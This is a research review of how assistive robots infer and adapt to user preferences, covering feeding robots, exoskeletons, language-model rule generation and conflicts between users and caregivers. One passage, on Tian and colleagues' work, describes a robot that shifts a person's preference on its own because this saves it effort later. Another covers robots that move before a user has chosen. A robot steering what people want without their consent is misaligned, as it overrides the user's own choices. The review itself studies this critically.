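A robot can't tell who owns a mug by looking at it. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use smart glasses to let a household robot see what the wearer sees and ask about it. If someone is drinking from a mug, the robot might ask what they usually drink from. A language model gives each possible question two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to the current activity and one for usefulness to the robot. The system multiplies the scores and asks the question with the highest product, or no question if every product is zero.

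Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied household objects in a simulated home. In one round they decided what to tell the robot, in another it asked questions afterwards, and in another it asked while they worked:

| Average rating, 1–7 (lower is better) | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
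| Having to recall what they had been doing | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Overall workload | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The differences in the first two rows were significant, but those in interruption and overall workload were not. Eleven people liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. One participant complained that when the robot said it had remembered an answer, it didn't say what it had remembered. The study measured people's experience of teaching the robot, so it doesn't show whether the robot later chose the right mug.

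People also correct robots in relative terms, as in "more gently than before". *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) turns such instructions into a number. From demonstrations, the system learns a scale on which equal steps correspond to roughly equal changes in movement. A language model receives the meaning of the scale's two ends and the robot's current setting, then picks a new setting. For "slightly more" or "slightly less", it is instructed to move by 10 to 20 per cent of the range.

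They tested the system on wiping a table in simulation and on folding a T-shirt with a real arm. It needed descriptions of only the two extremes, such as the gentlest and firmest wipe, but was about as accurate as a robot trained with descriptions of every style in the data. When the prompt repeatedly called for a slightly looser fold, the system's folds became steadily looser, whereas those of the comparison systems soon stopped changing. But another language model wrote the prompts, and real people may be less consistent.

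TacStyle also stores only its latest setting. For example, on a scale from 0 (the gentlest wipe) to 1 (the firmest), someone might find 0.8 too firm and ask for slightly less pressure, and the robot moves to 0.65. If that is a little too gentle and they ask for slightly more, the robot may return to 0.8. A robot that kept a belief about the preferred setting would treat the first instruction as evidence against 0.8 and try a setting between 0.65 and 0.8.

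### Can the robot trust its own confidence?

A robot's confidence is calibrated if the things it considers 80 per cent likely turn out to be true 80 per cent of the time. None of these studies demonstrates this for an individual user's preferences. KnowNo comes closest, because its designers check its threshold against labelled examples. But they check how often the correct option remains on the list, not whether each option's probability is right. The robot also asks whenever two options remain, whether the wrong choice would mean a different cup or a metal bowl in the microwave. To account for the stakes, it would need probabilities suitable for calculating expected rewards.

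Aliasghari and Nejat did not test whether PARAssist's scores, which look like probabilities, can be read as probabilities. In each home scenario, the system learned when the user wanted help from eight clear requests and a sample of tasks the user did alone. That is very little evidence for a model with 15 inputs. EgoAsk's scores are rough ratings, and TacStyle produces a setting with no measure of confidence, so it can't detect when it should ask.

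Robots that learn from comparisons keep probabilities, but these are calibrated only if the assumed model of the person is right. Researchers don't know a real person's θ, but they could check whether people choose, about 80 per cent of the time, the answers that the robot rated 80 per cent likely. A robot that failed this test would need a different β or a better model. Passing the test would not prove that the robot had inferred the right preferences, since several reward functions can predict the same answers.

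### Deciding whether an answer is worth the effort

The number of questions is a poor measure of effort. Each handover in Dennler and colleagues' study took nine seconds, so a comparison of two takes at least 18 seconds to watch and gives at most one bit of information. A ranking of three takes at least 27 seconds but can give up to 2.6 bits. Ranking is more efficient for someone who can drag items around a screen, but someone using a single switch might need many more presses to enter a ranking. The difficulty of each decision also matters, and users with paralysis have found repeated comparisons tiring.

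Even easy questions can add up. Hu and colleagues allowed up to three per object, which would mean up to 600 for a home with 200 objects. Participants in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study needed to give about 50 answers to teach one feature well. A robot could spread such questions over weeks and let the user postpone them, but until it had the answers, it would have to act on what it already knew.

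Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule allows a different penalty for each question, and a designer could also set different penalties for different users. If answering is harder for someone, the robot should ask them less and rely more on choices that are safe under any likely preference. In the first feeding example, the slow approach was worth 5.8 points on average and knowing the diner's preference was worth 10. With reliable answers, the robot should therefore ask if the interruption's penalty is less than 4.2 points, and approach slowly without asking if it is more.

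## Studies over repeated sessions: how preferences move

Asking a user about a preference is worth more effort if the answer stays true for a long time. A diner who chooses to have the robot approach slowly at the first meal may want it to move faster by the tenth, and a robot that never asks again will keep acting on the old answer. To study how preferences change, researchers must measure the same people more than once and consider whether the robot's help caused the change.

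### Exoskeleton users who tune their own help

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to help them move. It suits this research because wearers can adjust the help themselves, so researchers can read their preferences directly from the settings. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) fitted ankle exoskeletons to 24 people without disabilities, half of whom were new to the technology. As they walked, participants adjusted how hard the device pushed and when in each step the push peaked. They did this by touching points on a blank grid, without knowing what either axis controlled, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

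Participants took 105 seconds on average to settle on a setting. The strength they preferred ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, a measure of turning force, while one person's repeated choices had a standard deviation of only 1.7. Preferred strength therefore varied much more between people than within one person. The evidence for this is weaker for timing, where preferences spanned about 5 per cent of the walking cycle and repeated choices had a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent. Height and weight, which engineers often use to tune such devices, did not predict people's preferences.

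As the experiment went on, the newcomers chose stronger help. The participants who already knew about exoskeletons chose stronger help than the newcomers did. These results don't establish that everyone comes to prefer stronger help with experience, because the two groups were made up of different people. Those who knew about exoskeletons also had different technical backgrounds, and may have liked a strong push from the start.

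The newcomers may also have been learning to walk in the device. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before more training stopped reducing the energy they used. In the paper's own experiment, 11 people with no experience of exoskeletons tuned four timings of a hip device in 11 minutes on average, so they were probably still adapting when they chose. Even so, their settings cut the energy used in walking by 17 per cent compared with wearing the device with the assistance off. But participants felt less in control of their own walking with the assistance on, and a single session can't show whether that feeling fades.

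In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2026) used an exoskeleton to move the legs of ten young people through three walking patterns. One was predicted from the person's own measurements, one was an average, and one came from a random stranger. Participants did not rate the patterns significantly differently, but they found later trials more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever pattern they were walking in. A feeding robot that tried a slow approach at the first meal and a fast one at the second could easily mistake this effect for a preference for the fast approach, and would have to try the slow one again to find out.

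A later session can also check whether an earlier answer still holds, but the comparison has to be fine enough to reveal small shifts. The experiment in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* had a tuning session and a validation session. Wearers answered fewer than 50 questions from its algorithm, and on average they preferred the settings it found to random ones 88 per cent of the time. Someone whose preference had shifted slightly would probably still choose the old setting over a random one. Comparing the old setting with nearby ones would be a better test for drift.

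### Leading or following

When a person and a robot disagree about how to do something, either can adapt to the other. *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) describes research on human teams whose members adapted to each other and performed better as a result. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa extended this idea to robots in 2017, with a robot that estimates how adaptable a person is and changes its actions to match.

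An example with invented numbers shows why the estimate matters. A man puts his left arm into his jacket first, but the robot helping him has calculated that starting with his stiff right arm would be better. Each morning is worth 10 points if they both start with the right arm, 6 if they both start with the left, and 0 if they struggle. The robot assigns equal probability to the man being flexible, with an 80 per cent chance of switching to the right arm after a struggle, and to his being set in his ways, with a 10 per cent chance.

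Over five mornings, following him is worth 30 points. If the robot insists on the first morning, it loses that morning's points but has a 45 per cent chance of changing his routine for the other four. That makes insisting worth 31.2 points, so the robot insists. If he doesn't switch, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that he is flexible from 50 to 18 per cent. Over the remaining four mornings, insisting again would then be worth 20.7 points and following him would be worth 24, so the robot follows him.

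The calculation leaves out the struggle's effect on the man's trust. Newman and colleagues cite research in which robots that disregarded people's preferences lost those people's trust, and the team's performance suffered. In this example, a loss of trust worth more than 1.2 points would make it better to follow him from the start. The robot may also be wrong about his right arm. If he does switch, the robot can't tell from seeing him start with the right arm every morning whether he has come to prefer it or has just stopped arguing.

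### Help that arrives before the choice

A robot can influence someone without forcing a choice. In shared autonomy, for example, the robot's arm may start moving towards one of two cups before the user has decided between them.

Newman and colleagues tested this with sweets. Participants looked at three bins of unfamiliar sweets and pressed a button to choose one. A robot arm handed them the bin, and they kept what they chose. In the first two rounds, the robot waited for the button. In the third, depending on the participant's group, it waited again, moved early towards the bin that the person's gaze suggested they liked most, or moved early towards the one they seemed to like least. The researchers analysed data from 99 people, 33 in each group, who each took part for about 15 minutes.

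The robot's early movements did not significantly change how often people chose the bin it moved towards, compared with what the researchers would have expected without them. However, a study of this size could easily miss a shift of 20 percentage points. The researchers also had only a rough idea of what each person had wanted. Predictions from gaze were right 44 per cent of the time in the second round, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and were no better than guessing in the third round for people whose robot waited. Asking people would have given a clearer answer, but might itself have changed their choice.

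Some comments suggest that the movement did matter to individuals. One person felt that the robot wanted them to take the middle bin and picked a different bin than they had originally wanted. Another briefly considered switching but kept to their choice because it would make the robot's job easier. If influence pushes some people towards the robot's guess and others away from it, an average can hide both effects.

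Even a small influence on a person's choices could build up if the robot learns from those choices. Suppose it guesses that a woman wants tea and reaches for it, and she accepts because asking for something else is a nuisance. If the robot counts this as a free choice, it will be more confident tomorrow that she wants tea and will reach for it sooner. The robot could avoid this by sometimes waiting for her to choose, and by giving less weight to choices she makes after it has moved.

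### Steering what people learn

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, designed a robot that takes such influence into account when it plans. They treat what a person believes or wants as part of the state of an MDP. A neural network predicts how each experience will change it:

person's next internal model = f(their initial model, what they have seen and done so far)

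The robot can choose actions partly to teach the person how it behaves. Suppose an arm drifts five centimetres to one side on each movement. A new user expects no drift, and after each attempt their expectation moves a fifth of the way towards the drift they saw. After three attempts, they expect a drift of 2.4 centimetres. If the robot exaggerates the drift to ten centimetres, they expect 4.9 centimetres after three attempts, which is close to the true drift, and the robot can stop exaggerating.

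Tian and colleagues trained their network on 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures, then tested the teaching on ten others. Each made three attempts of about a minute with teaching and three without, on arms that drifted in different directions. People steered significantly better with teaching, and the robot did exaggerate the drift at first. But the participants didn't feel they had improved more or understood the arm better. The researchers suggest the sessions were too short for them to notice.

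The network models an average learner, so it could work poorly for people who learn unusually fast or slowly. In the example above, someone who closes half the gap each time would expect a drift of 8.8 centimetres after three exaggerated attempts, which is much further from the truth than the 4.4 they would have expected without teaching.

The same method can change what people want. In one simulation, a person steered a robot arm straight towards a cup, although coming down from above gave a better grip by the robot's standard. The robot's objective was to do the task well by that standard while intervening as little as possible. Nobody told it to change the person's preference, but pushing hard at the start did so, which saved effort later. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward MDPs expose this kind of incentive. Changing the preference is helpful if the robot's standard is right about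 the grip, which the simulation assumed. Tian and colleagues tested this kind of influence only on simulated people.

### A week of exercises

In *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics* (2018), Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues wanted to infer preferences that carry over from one task to another. Four people aged 20 to 24 exercised with a robot about twice a day for five days, choosing freely from 16 exercises meant to prevent strain from office work. Before each session, the robot showed them a physical therapist's advice, such as to work on the neck, and the advice varied at random. *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning* (Woodworth, 2020) describes the experiment in more detail.

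The method, called observational repeated IRL, divides a person's reward into two parts:

reward = θ · features + k × (reward for following the advice)

Here the robot has to infer both θ, what the person likes regardless of the advice, and k, how much a particular piece of advice influences them. Because the advice varied, the robot could distinguish someone who likes neck exercises from someone who does them when told to. It learned, for instance, that one participant preferred to stand and liked back exercises.

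The more sessions the robot had seen, the better it predicted how long people would exercise in the next one. This was a fairly easy test, since the robot ended any session that passed ten minutes. People may also have become more predictable as they settled into a routine.

The method can't detect a change in taste, because it fits a single θ to the whole week. If someone stood on Monday and Tuesday and lay down on Thursday and Friday, it would infer that they had little preference either way, which might not be true on any of those days. Woodworth says a home assistant should understand that preferences shift, but the experiment did not test this.

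### Habit or a stable preference?

In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 241,517 parcel deliveries at 32 Chinese universities between January and November 2024. Customers could choose a robot vehicle or a human courier. Compared with new customers, people whose last delivery had come by robot were 25 percentage points more likely to choose the robot, and people whose last delivery had come from a courier were 50 points less likely. Each additional past robot delivery raised the chance by at most another 0.2 points.

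Li and colleagues interpret this as habit, but stable preferences could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the customers choose the robot 93 per cent of the time and the other half 7 per cent, and nobody's past choices affect their next one. Someone who has just chosen the robot probably belongs to the half that likes it, so the probability that they will choose it again is 87 per cent. For someone who has just chosen a courier, the probability of choosing the robot next is 13 per cent. The difference is 74 points, about the same as in the real data. The analysis of past choices did not allow for each person's usual preference, so it cannot separate habit from stable preferences.

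The records also show that choices can change a lot when only the circumstances change. When one station cut its fee for human delivery from two yuan to one, the share of deliveries made by robot fell by 27 percentage points, after accounting for each customer's usual choices. A system that ignored the price would have inferred that customers had come to like robots less.

### Four explanations for the same change

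Suppose a diner chooses slow bites in the first week with a feeding robot and fast ones in the sixth. Their taste may have changed, but at least three other explanations would produce the same record:

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste changed | They now mind waiting more | They still choose fast bites after tests for the other explanations |
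| Skill grew | They have learned when to lean forward | They take fast bites more easily than before, and people who practise fast bites first choose them sooner |
| Novelty wore off | The arm no longer makes them nervous | They choose slow bites again after a long break, or with an unfamiliar arm that moves in the same way |
| Context differed | They ate with friends in week one and alone in week six | They choose slow bites again when friends visit |

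Some evidence suggests that a robot influences people more when it is new to them. Newman and colleagues cite an experiment with 15 people in which a robot's movements changed the plans of about two thirds of them, but the effect weakened as people got used to the robot.

One study could test all four explanations. Researchers would start different people in different weeks, so that a change in the weather or the menu did not coincide with everyone's sixth week. At each visit, diners would make the same choices under the same conditions and take the same skill test. A randomly chosen group would practise fast bites beforehand, and everyone would return after a break of several weeks. The researchers would also assign the robot's starting speed at random. If people who started with a fast robot still wanted faster bites months later, the robot had probably influenced them.

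Judging skill and ability takes particular care with disabled users. Woodworth gives the example of someone who stops raising their left arm, perhaps because of a bad shoulder. The robot could explain why raising the arm matters and ask them to do it. If they can, they had probably been choosing not to.

Researchers would also need several measurements at each visit. Given the scatter that Ingraham and colleagues found, two single settings from the same person could differ by up to about 4.7 newton-metres by chance, which is as large as many real changes are likely to be. Averaging four settings per visit would halve that difference.

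The existing studies are far too short for such a design. Woodworth followed four people for five days, and the other laboratory results come mostly from minutes or hours of use. The delivery records cover eleven months but contain only about four choices per customer, and those were between services rather than robot behaviors. The filter described earlier, which lets a robot gradually forget old evidence, requires an estimate of how often preferences change. None of these studies provides one for a person who uses an assistive robot every day, and the home deployments in the next section lasted only about five days.

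## Studies with disabled people, in laboratories and at home

Few participants in the experiments described so far needed help eating. People who do need help may want a robot to learn different things, and there are some things they would rather it didn't learn.

### What people want a robot to know

Kashyap and colleagues asked their six disabled participants to imagine eating at a restaurant with a robot's help. In sessions of 75 to 90 minutes, each person described scenes, an image generator drew them, and the researchers asked what the robot was doing and why. The participants agreed that a robot should learn their needs and that they should be able to show it some of their preferences directly. A woman with spinal muscular atrophy suggested a teaching mode and wanted the robot to learn how small to cut her food. Participants also suggested that the robot learn their voices so it could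 tell them apart from other people at the table.

The participants did not want the robot to learn about their disabilities, and the woman with tremors said so outright. Kashyap and colleagues recommend that robots respond to symptoms they can observe, or to what users choose to tell them, without inferring a diagnosis. This could be difficult in practice. Participants also expected a robot to notice how they were doing, and the man with multiple sclerosis said his friends can tell he is tired when he seems less excited by the conversation or his hand shakes more. In the noisy-rational model, a robot could respond by lowering β for the evening, so that it gives less weight to each slip of the hand. This requires no diagnosis, but a record of β over several months might still reveal the course of an illness. Deleting the estimate after each meal would protect the person's privacy, but the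 robot would have to estimate β again at the next one.

A larger set of interviews shows how much people's wishes differ. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) showed videos of a feeding robot to 21 care recipients and sorted their requests into 46 types. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head. The reward function in the first section can't represent this because it has a single weight on speed. The robot would need a separate feature for speed close to the face. Another person has a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing, and has to eat slowly. They should be able to state this limit once, and the robot should not try to infer it from choices or trade it off against waiting time.

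People also disagreed about how much the robot should decide. One wanted it to choose the bites during social meals. Another said that pressing a switch and then waiting made them feel they were no longer in control. Padmanabha and colleagues cite Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 2020 study of people with mobility impairments, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, as evidence that people often feel less in control when a feeding robot does more by itself.

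### Ten people with paralysis and 153 comparisons

Interviews can reveal what people care about, but a robot also needs each user's own settings. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* compared three ways of asking for them. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen and bringing them to someone. They then gave their views on its speed, its distance and how often it announced what it was doing:

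| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Picked a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Comparisons | Chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 |
| Open feedback | Said or typed what they thought | 6 min 16 s |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants found comparisons more demanding than open feedback on every measure of workload. But asking about every possible pair is the least efficient way to use comparisons. Fifteen well-chosen questions, as many as Bıyık and colleagues used to test each of their rules, would take 11 minutes at the same pace. The paper argues that even well-chosen comparisons would be too demanding for people with paralysis, but did not test this.

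The questionnaire compared better with open feedback. It took two minutes less, and the differences in workload were small. On average, participants found open feedback less demanding mentally and physically, but slightly more effortful and frustrating. The researchers attribute the last two results to one participant who had just spent half an hour on comparisons. Their main argument for open feedback is that someone has to write new questions whenever a robot gains a new ability, whereas people can comment on anything they see. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

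### Turning a comment into a rule

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to turn each person's comments into instructions for the robot. They prompted it to reason as an occupational therapist would. For each stage of the task, the model sorted the person's comments and medical background under headings from an occupational therapy framework, such as habits, surroundings and physical limits. It then wrote a default for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason. For example, the robot should stop at a medium distance, but further away when it approaches the user's side, because the user disliked having it in their personal space.

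Next, the model turns these statements into a decision tree for each setting. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a level. A simple tree might set a low speed if the robot is approaching the user and a medium speed if not. The system repeats the whole process ten times. A second language model, GPT-5.1, checks that each question tests only one observable thing, that its two answers lead to distinct branches, and that every path ends in an allowed setting. The system keeps the set of trees with the highest score, or requests human review if none is perfect.

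This check covers only the form of the trees. A well-formed tree would get full marks even if it sent the robot rushing towards a frightened user, so people had to judge the content. Two experts confirmed that the trees preserved all 42 of the model's statements. Three occupational therapists then judged whether the trees were safe and matched what each person had said, and participants judged the trees made from their own comments. The paper reports favourable ratings from both groups. However, the 90 per cent figure it emphasises for the therapists measures how often all three scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale, so three low scores would also count as agreement.

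The therapists had two criticisms about inference. They thought the system should sometimes adjust the robot based on a diagnosis, before the user has said anything, which the woman with tremors did not want. They also wanted the robot to announce itself less often as the user became more comfortable. The system can't do this because it writes its rules once and does not update them.

The paper calls the model's statements "beliefs", but they have no probabilities, which a robot needs to decide whether to ask. In the feeding example from the first section, a robot that is 60 per cent sure someone wants a slow approach should ask, because asking is worth 8 points and going slowly is worth 7.6. At 90 per cent it should go slowly without asking, for 9.4 points. With only the rule "slow", the robot would act the same way in both cases. The rule also doesn't record whether it is based on one offhand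 remark or twenty complaints, so the robot can't tell how much evidence it should take to overturn it.

The ten repetitions could have provided a rough measure of uncertainty. If seven sets of trees specified a low speed and three a medium one, the comments were probably ambiguous, and the robot could ask about speed. The system instead keeps one set and discards the rest. This loses information but gives users rules they can read and object to, which would be hard with a probability distribution over weights. However, participants approved the rules without experiencing them, because no robot has yet run the trees.

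### Bite timing with a dial

Padmanabha and colleagues' feeding system infers when to move and has a dial that sets how assertive it is. Its model was trained on data from 14 people without impairments. The two disabled people who tried it at home ate six bites alone and six in company. Both thought the timing was right when they ate alone, and both gave the highest possible score for feeling in control, although the robot was deciding when to move. Perhaps people don't need to start every bite themselves to feel in control, as long as the robot holds back when they talk or chew.

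When the woman was with other people, she found that the robot acted slightly too early. She had tried settings 1, 3 and 5 and kept 5, the most assertive, so setting 4 might have suited her better when she was talking. A robot that learned from her reaction could have tried setting 4, but this one stayed on the setting she had chosen.

The inference had also caused a problem in the earlier laboratory trial, where the robot stopped when people opened their mouths as the fork arrived. For the home trial, the researchers made the robot complete its approach once it was within five centimetres of the mouth. This solved the problem, but the robot no longer paused for someone who started talking at the last moment.

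The researchers tested only this method at home, so they can't say whether the two users would have liked a button just as much. The woman did prefer the robot to her caregivers. She said they offer her food while she is talking and watch her less closely when the television is on.

### Ten meals in one home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot meant to feed people whole meals outside the laboratory. Five disabled people, and a man with quadriplegia who had helped design it, first used the robot on a university campus to eat a meal of their choice. A bite typically took from one to almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The robot picked up food on 65 to 88 per cent of its attempts, depending on the user. Earlier work by Bhattacharjee and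 colleagues had suggested that about 80 per cent is enough for practical use. Users' grades on a standard usability scale ranged from A+ down to an F from a man who already had his own way of feeding himself.

The man who had helped with the design then used the robot at home to eat ten meals over five days. The robot learned only how to pick up food from experience. It has seven ways of moving the fork and learns to choose among them based on the food's appearance. This is not preference learning, because the robot can check for itself whether the food is on the fork.

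The man chose everything else. He selected each piece of food on a live camera image. In a settings menu, he could change where the arm waited, how close to his mouth it stopped, how fast it moved near his face, and which steps needed his permission, and he could try out each change immediately. Being able to adjust the arm mattered because he spent alternate days in bed and in his wheelchair, and the positions of his plate, laptop and mouth-operated joystick kept changing. He checked the arm's positions at the start of every meal.

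One of the robot's main problems was finding his face. Once, reflections on his forehead interfered with the camera's view, so a caregiver put a cap on his head. When the light was too poor for him to trust the robot near his eyes, he steered the arm himself. He made this easier by changing the arm's waiting position so that he could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button. In six of the ten meals, the robot delivered at least 80 per cent of the bites by itself.

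If the robot had treated his settings as evidence of his preferences, it would have inferred that he liked the arm to wait in that spot, when he had chosen it to get around a fault. It might also have inferred that he liked the fork to approach at eye level. He wanted it to come from below, but no combination of settings would make it do so. Jonnavittula and Losey's method deals with this kind of error by comparing a person's choice only with the alternatives that were available to them. Here, the method would also have needed information about the robot's faults.

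The researchers' presence affected even the man's eating pace. He said that without them there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. A robot learning from him that week would have picked up the pace he keeps when people are waiting.

When the researchers discussed letting him define the obstacles around him for the robot's motion planner, he told them to automate it completely. The locations of obstacles are facts that sensors can in principle detect. He was much more willing to spend time on questions that only he could answer, such as how much room the arm should leave around his computer.

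### Changing a robot's behaviour in words

Jenamani and colleagues let people change a robot's settings by speaking or typing. Their robot, FEAST, can feed someone, hold a drink for them and position a cloth for wiping their mouth. Each skill has settings with a fixed range of values. For example, speed can be low, medium or high, and the robot can wait between 5 and 100 seconds before it continues by itself.

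A language model translates the user's requests into changes to these settings. The system checks that the settings exist and that the new values are within their ranges. The model can also add a step to a skill, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat from the user. If a change fails the safety checks, the robot reports this and keeps its old behaviour. Otherwise it makes the change and summarises it for the user. By the researchers' own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request from their interviews, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' robot.

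Two people who helped design FEAST each used it to eat three meals at home. They asked it to feed them as fast as it could, to dip a strawberry deeper into the cream, and to stop talking. It picked up food on about 89 per cent of its attempts. The researchers had to intervene 18 times over the six meals, often because of a network fault or a damaged marker on the cup.

The robot learned to recognize new gestures from examples. To create a gesture, a user records themselves making it a few times, records some movements that should not count, and describes the gesture in words. A language model then writes a program to detect it. The user with a spinal cord injury created a gesture of holding his mouth open for longer than usual, because talking to a friend could set off the standard signal for a bite. The robot inferred only what a movement meant, and he could test the detector before relying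 on it.

The language model sometimes misunderstood requests. When the user with multiple sclerosis asked to press a button at the end of each sip, the model applied the change to the fork and the cloth as well. The safety checks did not catch the mistake, because using a button for every tool is safe. The user noticed it in the robot's summary, asked several questions about how the robot now worked, and finally gave a separate instruction for each tool. A summary therefore gives some protection against a wrong inference if the user reads it, but a language model also writes the summary and could get that wrong too.

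Other requests exposed missing features. The same user wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken, but the robot had a single setting for how deeply to dip, so the user had to keep changing it between bites. At a social meal, the user set the robot to wait 100 seconds before offering the next bite, then ended up watching the countdown while trying to keep up with the conversation. They said they would choose a much longer wait next time, but 100 seconds is the maximum in the published range.

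Jenamani and colleagues leave long-term learning of a user's preferences to future work. The user with multiple sclerosis suggested one way to do it. Instead of repeating every request in a new setting, they could describe the occasion, and the robot could propose choices based on earlier meals for them to correct. The robot would then infer its starting point and rely on explicit requests for the rest.

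### When two people want different things

A caregiver often prepares the food, sets up the robot and corrects its mistakes. In Kashyap and colleagues' interviews, a woman with Parkinson's disease thought a caregiver could tell the robot what she had meant, since they would know her history. The robot could then treat the caregiver's correction as further evidence about the woman's preferences, with a separate β for how well the caregiver knows her. But caregivers also have their own preferences. Those who helped with Nanavati and colleagues' home trial said there was sometimes no time to set up the robot, and the man who used it thought it would be reasonable for them to feed him themselves if it took too long.

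Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a way for a robot to settle such conflicts by weighing arguments. In their example, a robot tests an older person for frailty, and the person and their caregiver disagree about whether to repeat a test. Each argument and each option starts with a base score between 0 and 1. An argument can support or attack an option or another argument, and this changes its strength:

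E = total strength of supporters − total strength of attackers

strength = base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

strength = base − base × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose, with invented scores, that "repeat" and "don't repeat" each have a base score of 0.5. The caregiver's argument for repeating the test, that the first result looks unreliable, has a score of 0.8. The older person's argument for not repeating it, that they don't feel safe, has a score of 0.6. Repeating then has a strength of 0.70 and not repeating 0.63, so the robot repeats the test. If it sees the person stumble, it can add its own argument against repeating, the risk of a fall, with a score of 0.7. The strength of repeating then drops to 0.50, so the robot stops.

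The robot can change its decision during a session without retraining, and can show which argument caused the change. But someone has to choose the base scores, and those scores can decide the outcome. If the older person's argument had started at 0.9, the robot would have stopped before the stumble. Strengths also add up, so two arguments of 0.4 count as much as one of 0.8. A fluent caregiver who gives four reasons could easily outweigh someone who finds speech difficult and gives one.

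The method also assumes that people's arguments are sincere. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when people have a reason to mislead the robot. In an ordinary assistance game, the person has no such reason because they and the robot share a reward function. When a robot serves several people, it might maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person still cares about their own.

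Suppose a woman likes a robot to bring her fork towards her at 10 centimetres per second. Her caregiver is short of time and prefers 20, the fastest speed that doesn't cause spills. Each demonstrates a speed, and the robot uses the average. If both demonstrate the speed they prefer, the robot moves the fork at 15. But if the caregiver demonstrates 30, the average is 20, which is what the caregiver wanted. The woman could respond by demonstrating a slower speed than she likes, and the robot would learn little about what either of them wants.

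Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in a simulated grid with two people and a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two people's preferences were similar, but could do better by demonstrating something other than what they wanted when the preferences were very different.

They use a theorem that Gibbard proved in 1973 to show that this problem is hard to avoid when demonstrations matter little in themselves compared with what the robot does afterwards. If people could have any preferences at all and the robot doesn't choose partly at random, everyone has a best way to act whatever the others do only if the robot has just two possible behaviours or one person always decides. More limited preferences allow other designs. For example, if two people are setting a robot's speed and each dislikes a speed more the further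 it is from their favourite, the robot could use the slower of the two favourites, and neither person would gain by exaggerating.

People have less reason to mislead the robot if they have to live with what they demonstrate. In the example, suppose the caregiver loses a point for every centimetre per second away from 20. Demonstrating 30 loses 10 points at each training meal and gains 5 at each later one, so it is worthwhile if the robot will serve more than twice as many meals as it trained on. Fickinger and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough demonstrations, any strategy that is dishonest too often does worse than an honest one. Unfortunately, a useful care robot would train for a few meals and then serve hundreds. The caregiver may not suffer the consequences of demonstrating a fast approach either, since the fork moves towards someone else's face.

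A robot that sees only each person's favourite option can choose badly even when everyone is honest. Suppose two caregivers slightly prefer lunch at noon to lunch at one o'clock, each valuing them at 0.51 and 0.49, while the person they care for values noon at 0 and one o'clock at 1. One o'clock has a total value of 1.98 and noon 1.02, but a robot that counts favourites would choose noon. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a robot that carries out a person's choice only the first time that person makes it, which pushes people to reveal their second and third preferences. They have not tested any of this with real people.

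For many decisions about personal care, one person should decide. The care recipient should choose how a fork approaches their mouth, for example, and then nobody else can gain by misleading the robot about it. Decisions about shared matters, such as mealtimes and setup time, should also take the caregiver into account, because a caregiver who bears too much of the burden may stop using the robot.

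### Why robots in homes rely on settings

The robots in these home trials used inference mainly for things that change from moment to moment, such as whether someone is still chewing, or that are tedious to specify, such as how to pick up a piece of broccoli. They relied on settings and requests for stable preferences that people can name.

One reason is speed. In the first section, a robot started with a 30 per cent probability that a user wanted a slow approach. If β is 1, it needs four more clicks on "slower" than on "faster" to raise that probability to 95 per cent. Because some clicks are mistakes, this would take about nine bites on average. The man in Nanavati and colleagues' study ate only 14 bites in his cafeteria meal, so the robot would have spent most of the meal learning a single preference that he could have set in seconds.

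Settings also don't depend on a model of how people choose. Someone who picks "slow" and dislikes it can see what is wrong and change it, whereas a wrong inference may be hard to notice or correct. Designers can also test the whole range of a setting in advance, which is a considerable advantage for a machine that brings a metal fork close to someone's face. But the trials don't show that inference would have worked worse, because none compared the two at home. The researchers were mostly trying to get a robot to deliver meals reliably.

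One person is enough to show that something is possible, such as eating ten meals at home with a robot, or to reveal an unforeseen fault. But the trials' small samples provide very little evidence of how common anything is. If none of ten randomly chosen users has a particular problem, up to 26 per cent of all users could still have it, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. With two users, the figure is 78 per cent.

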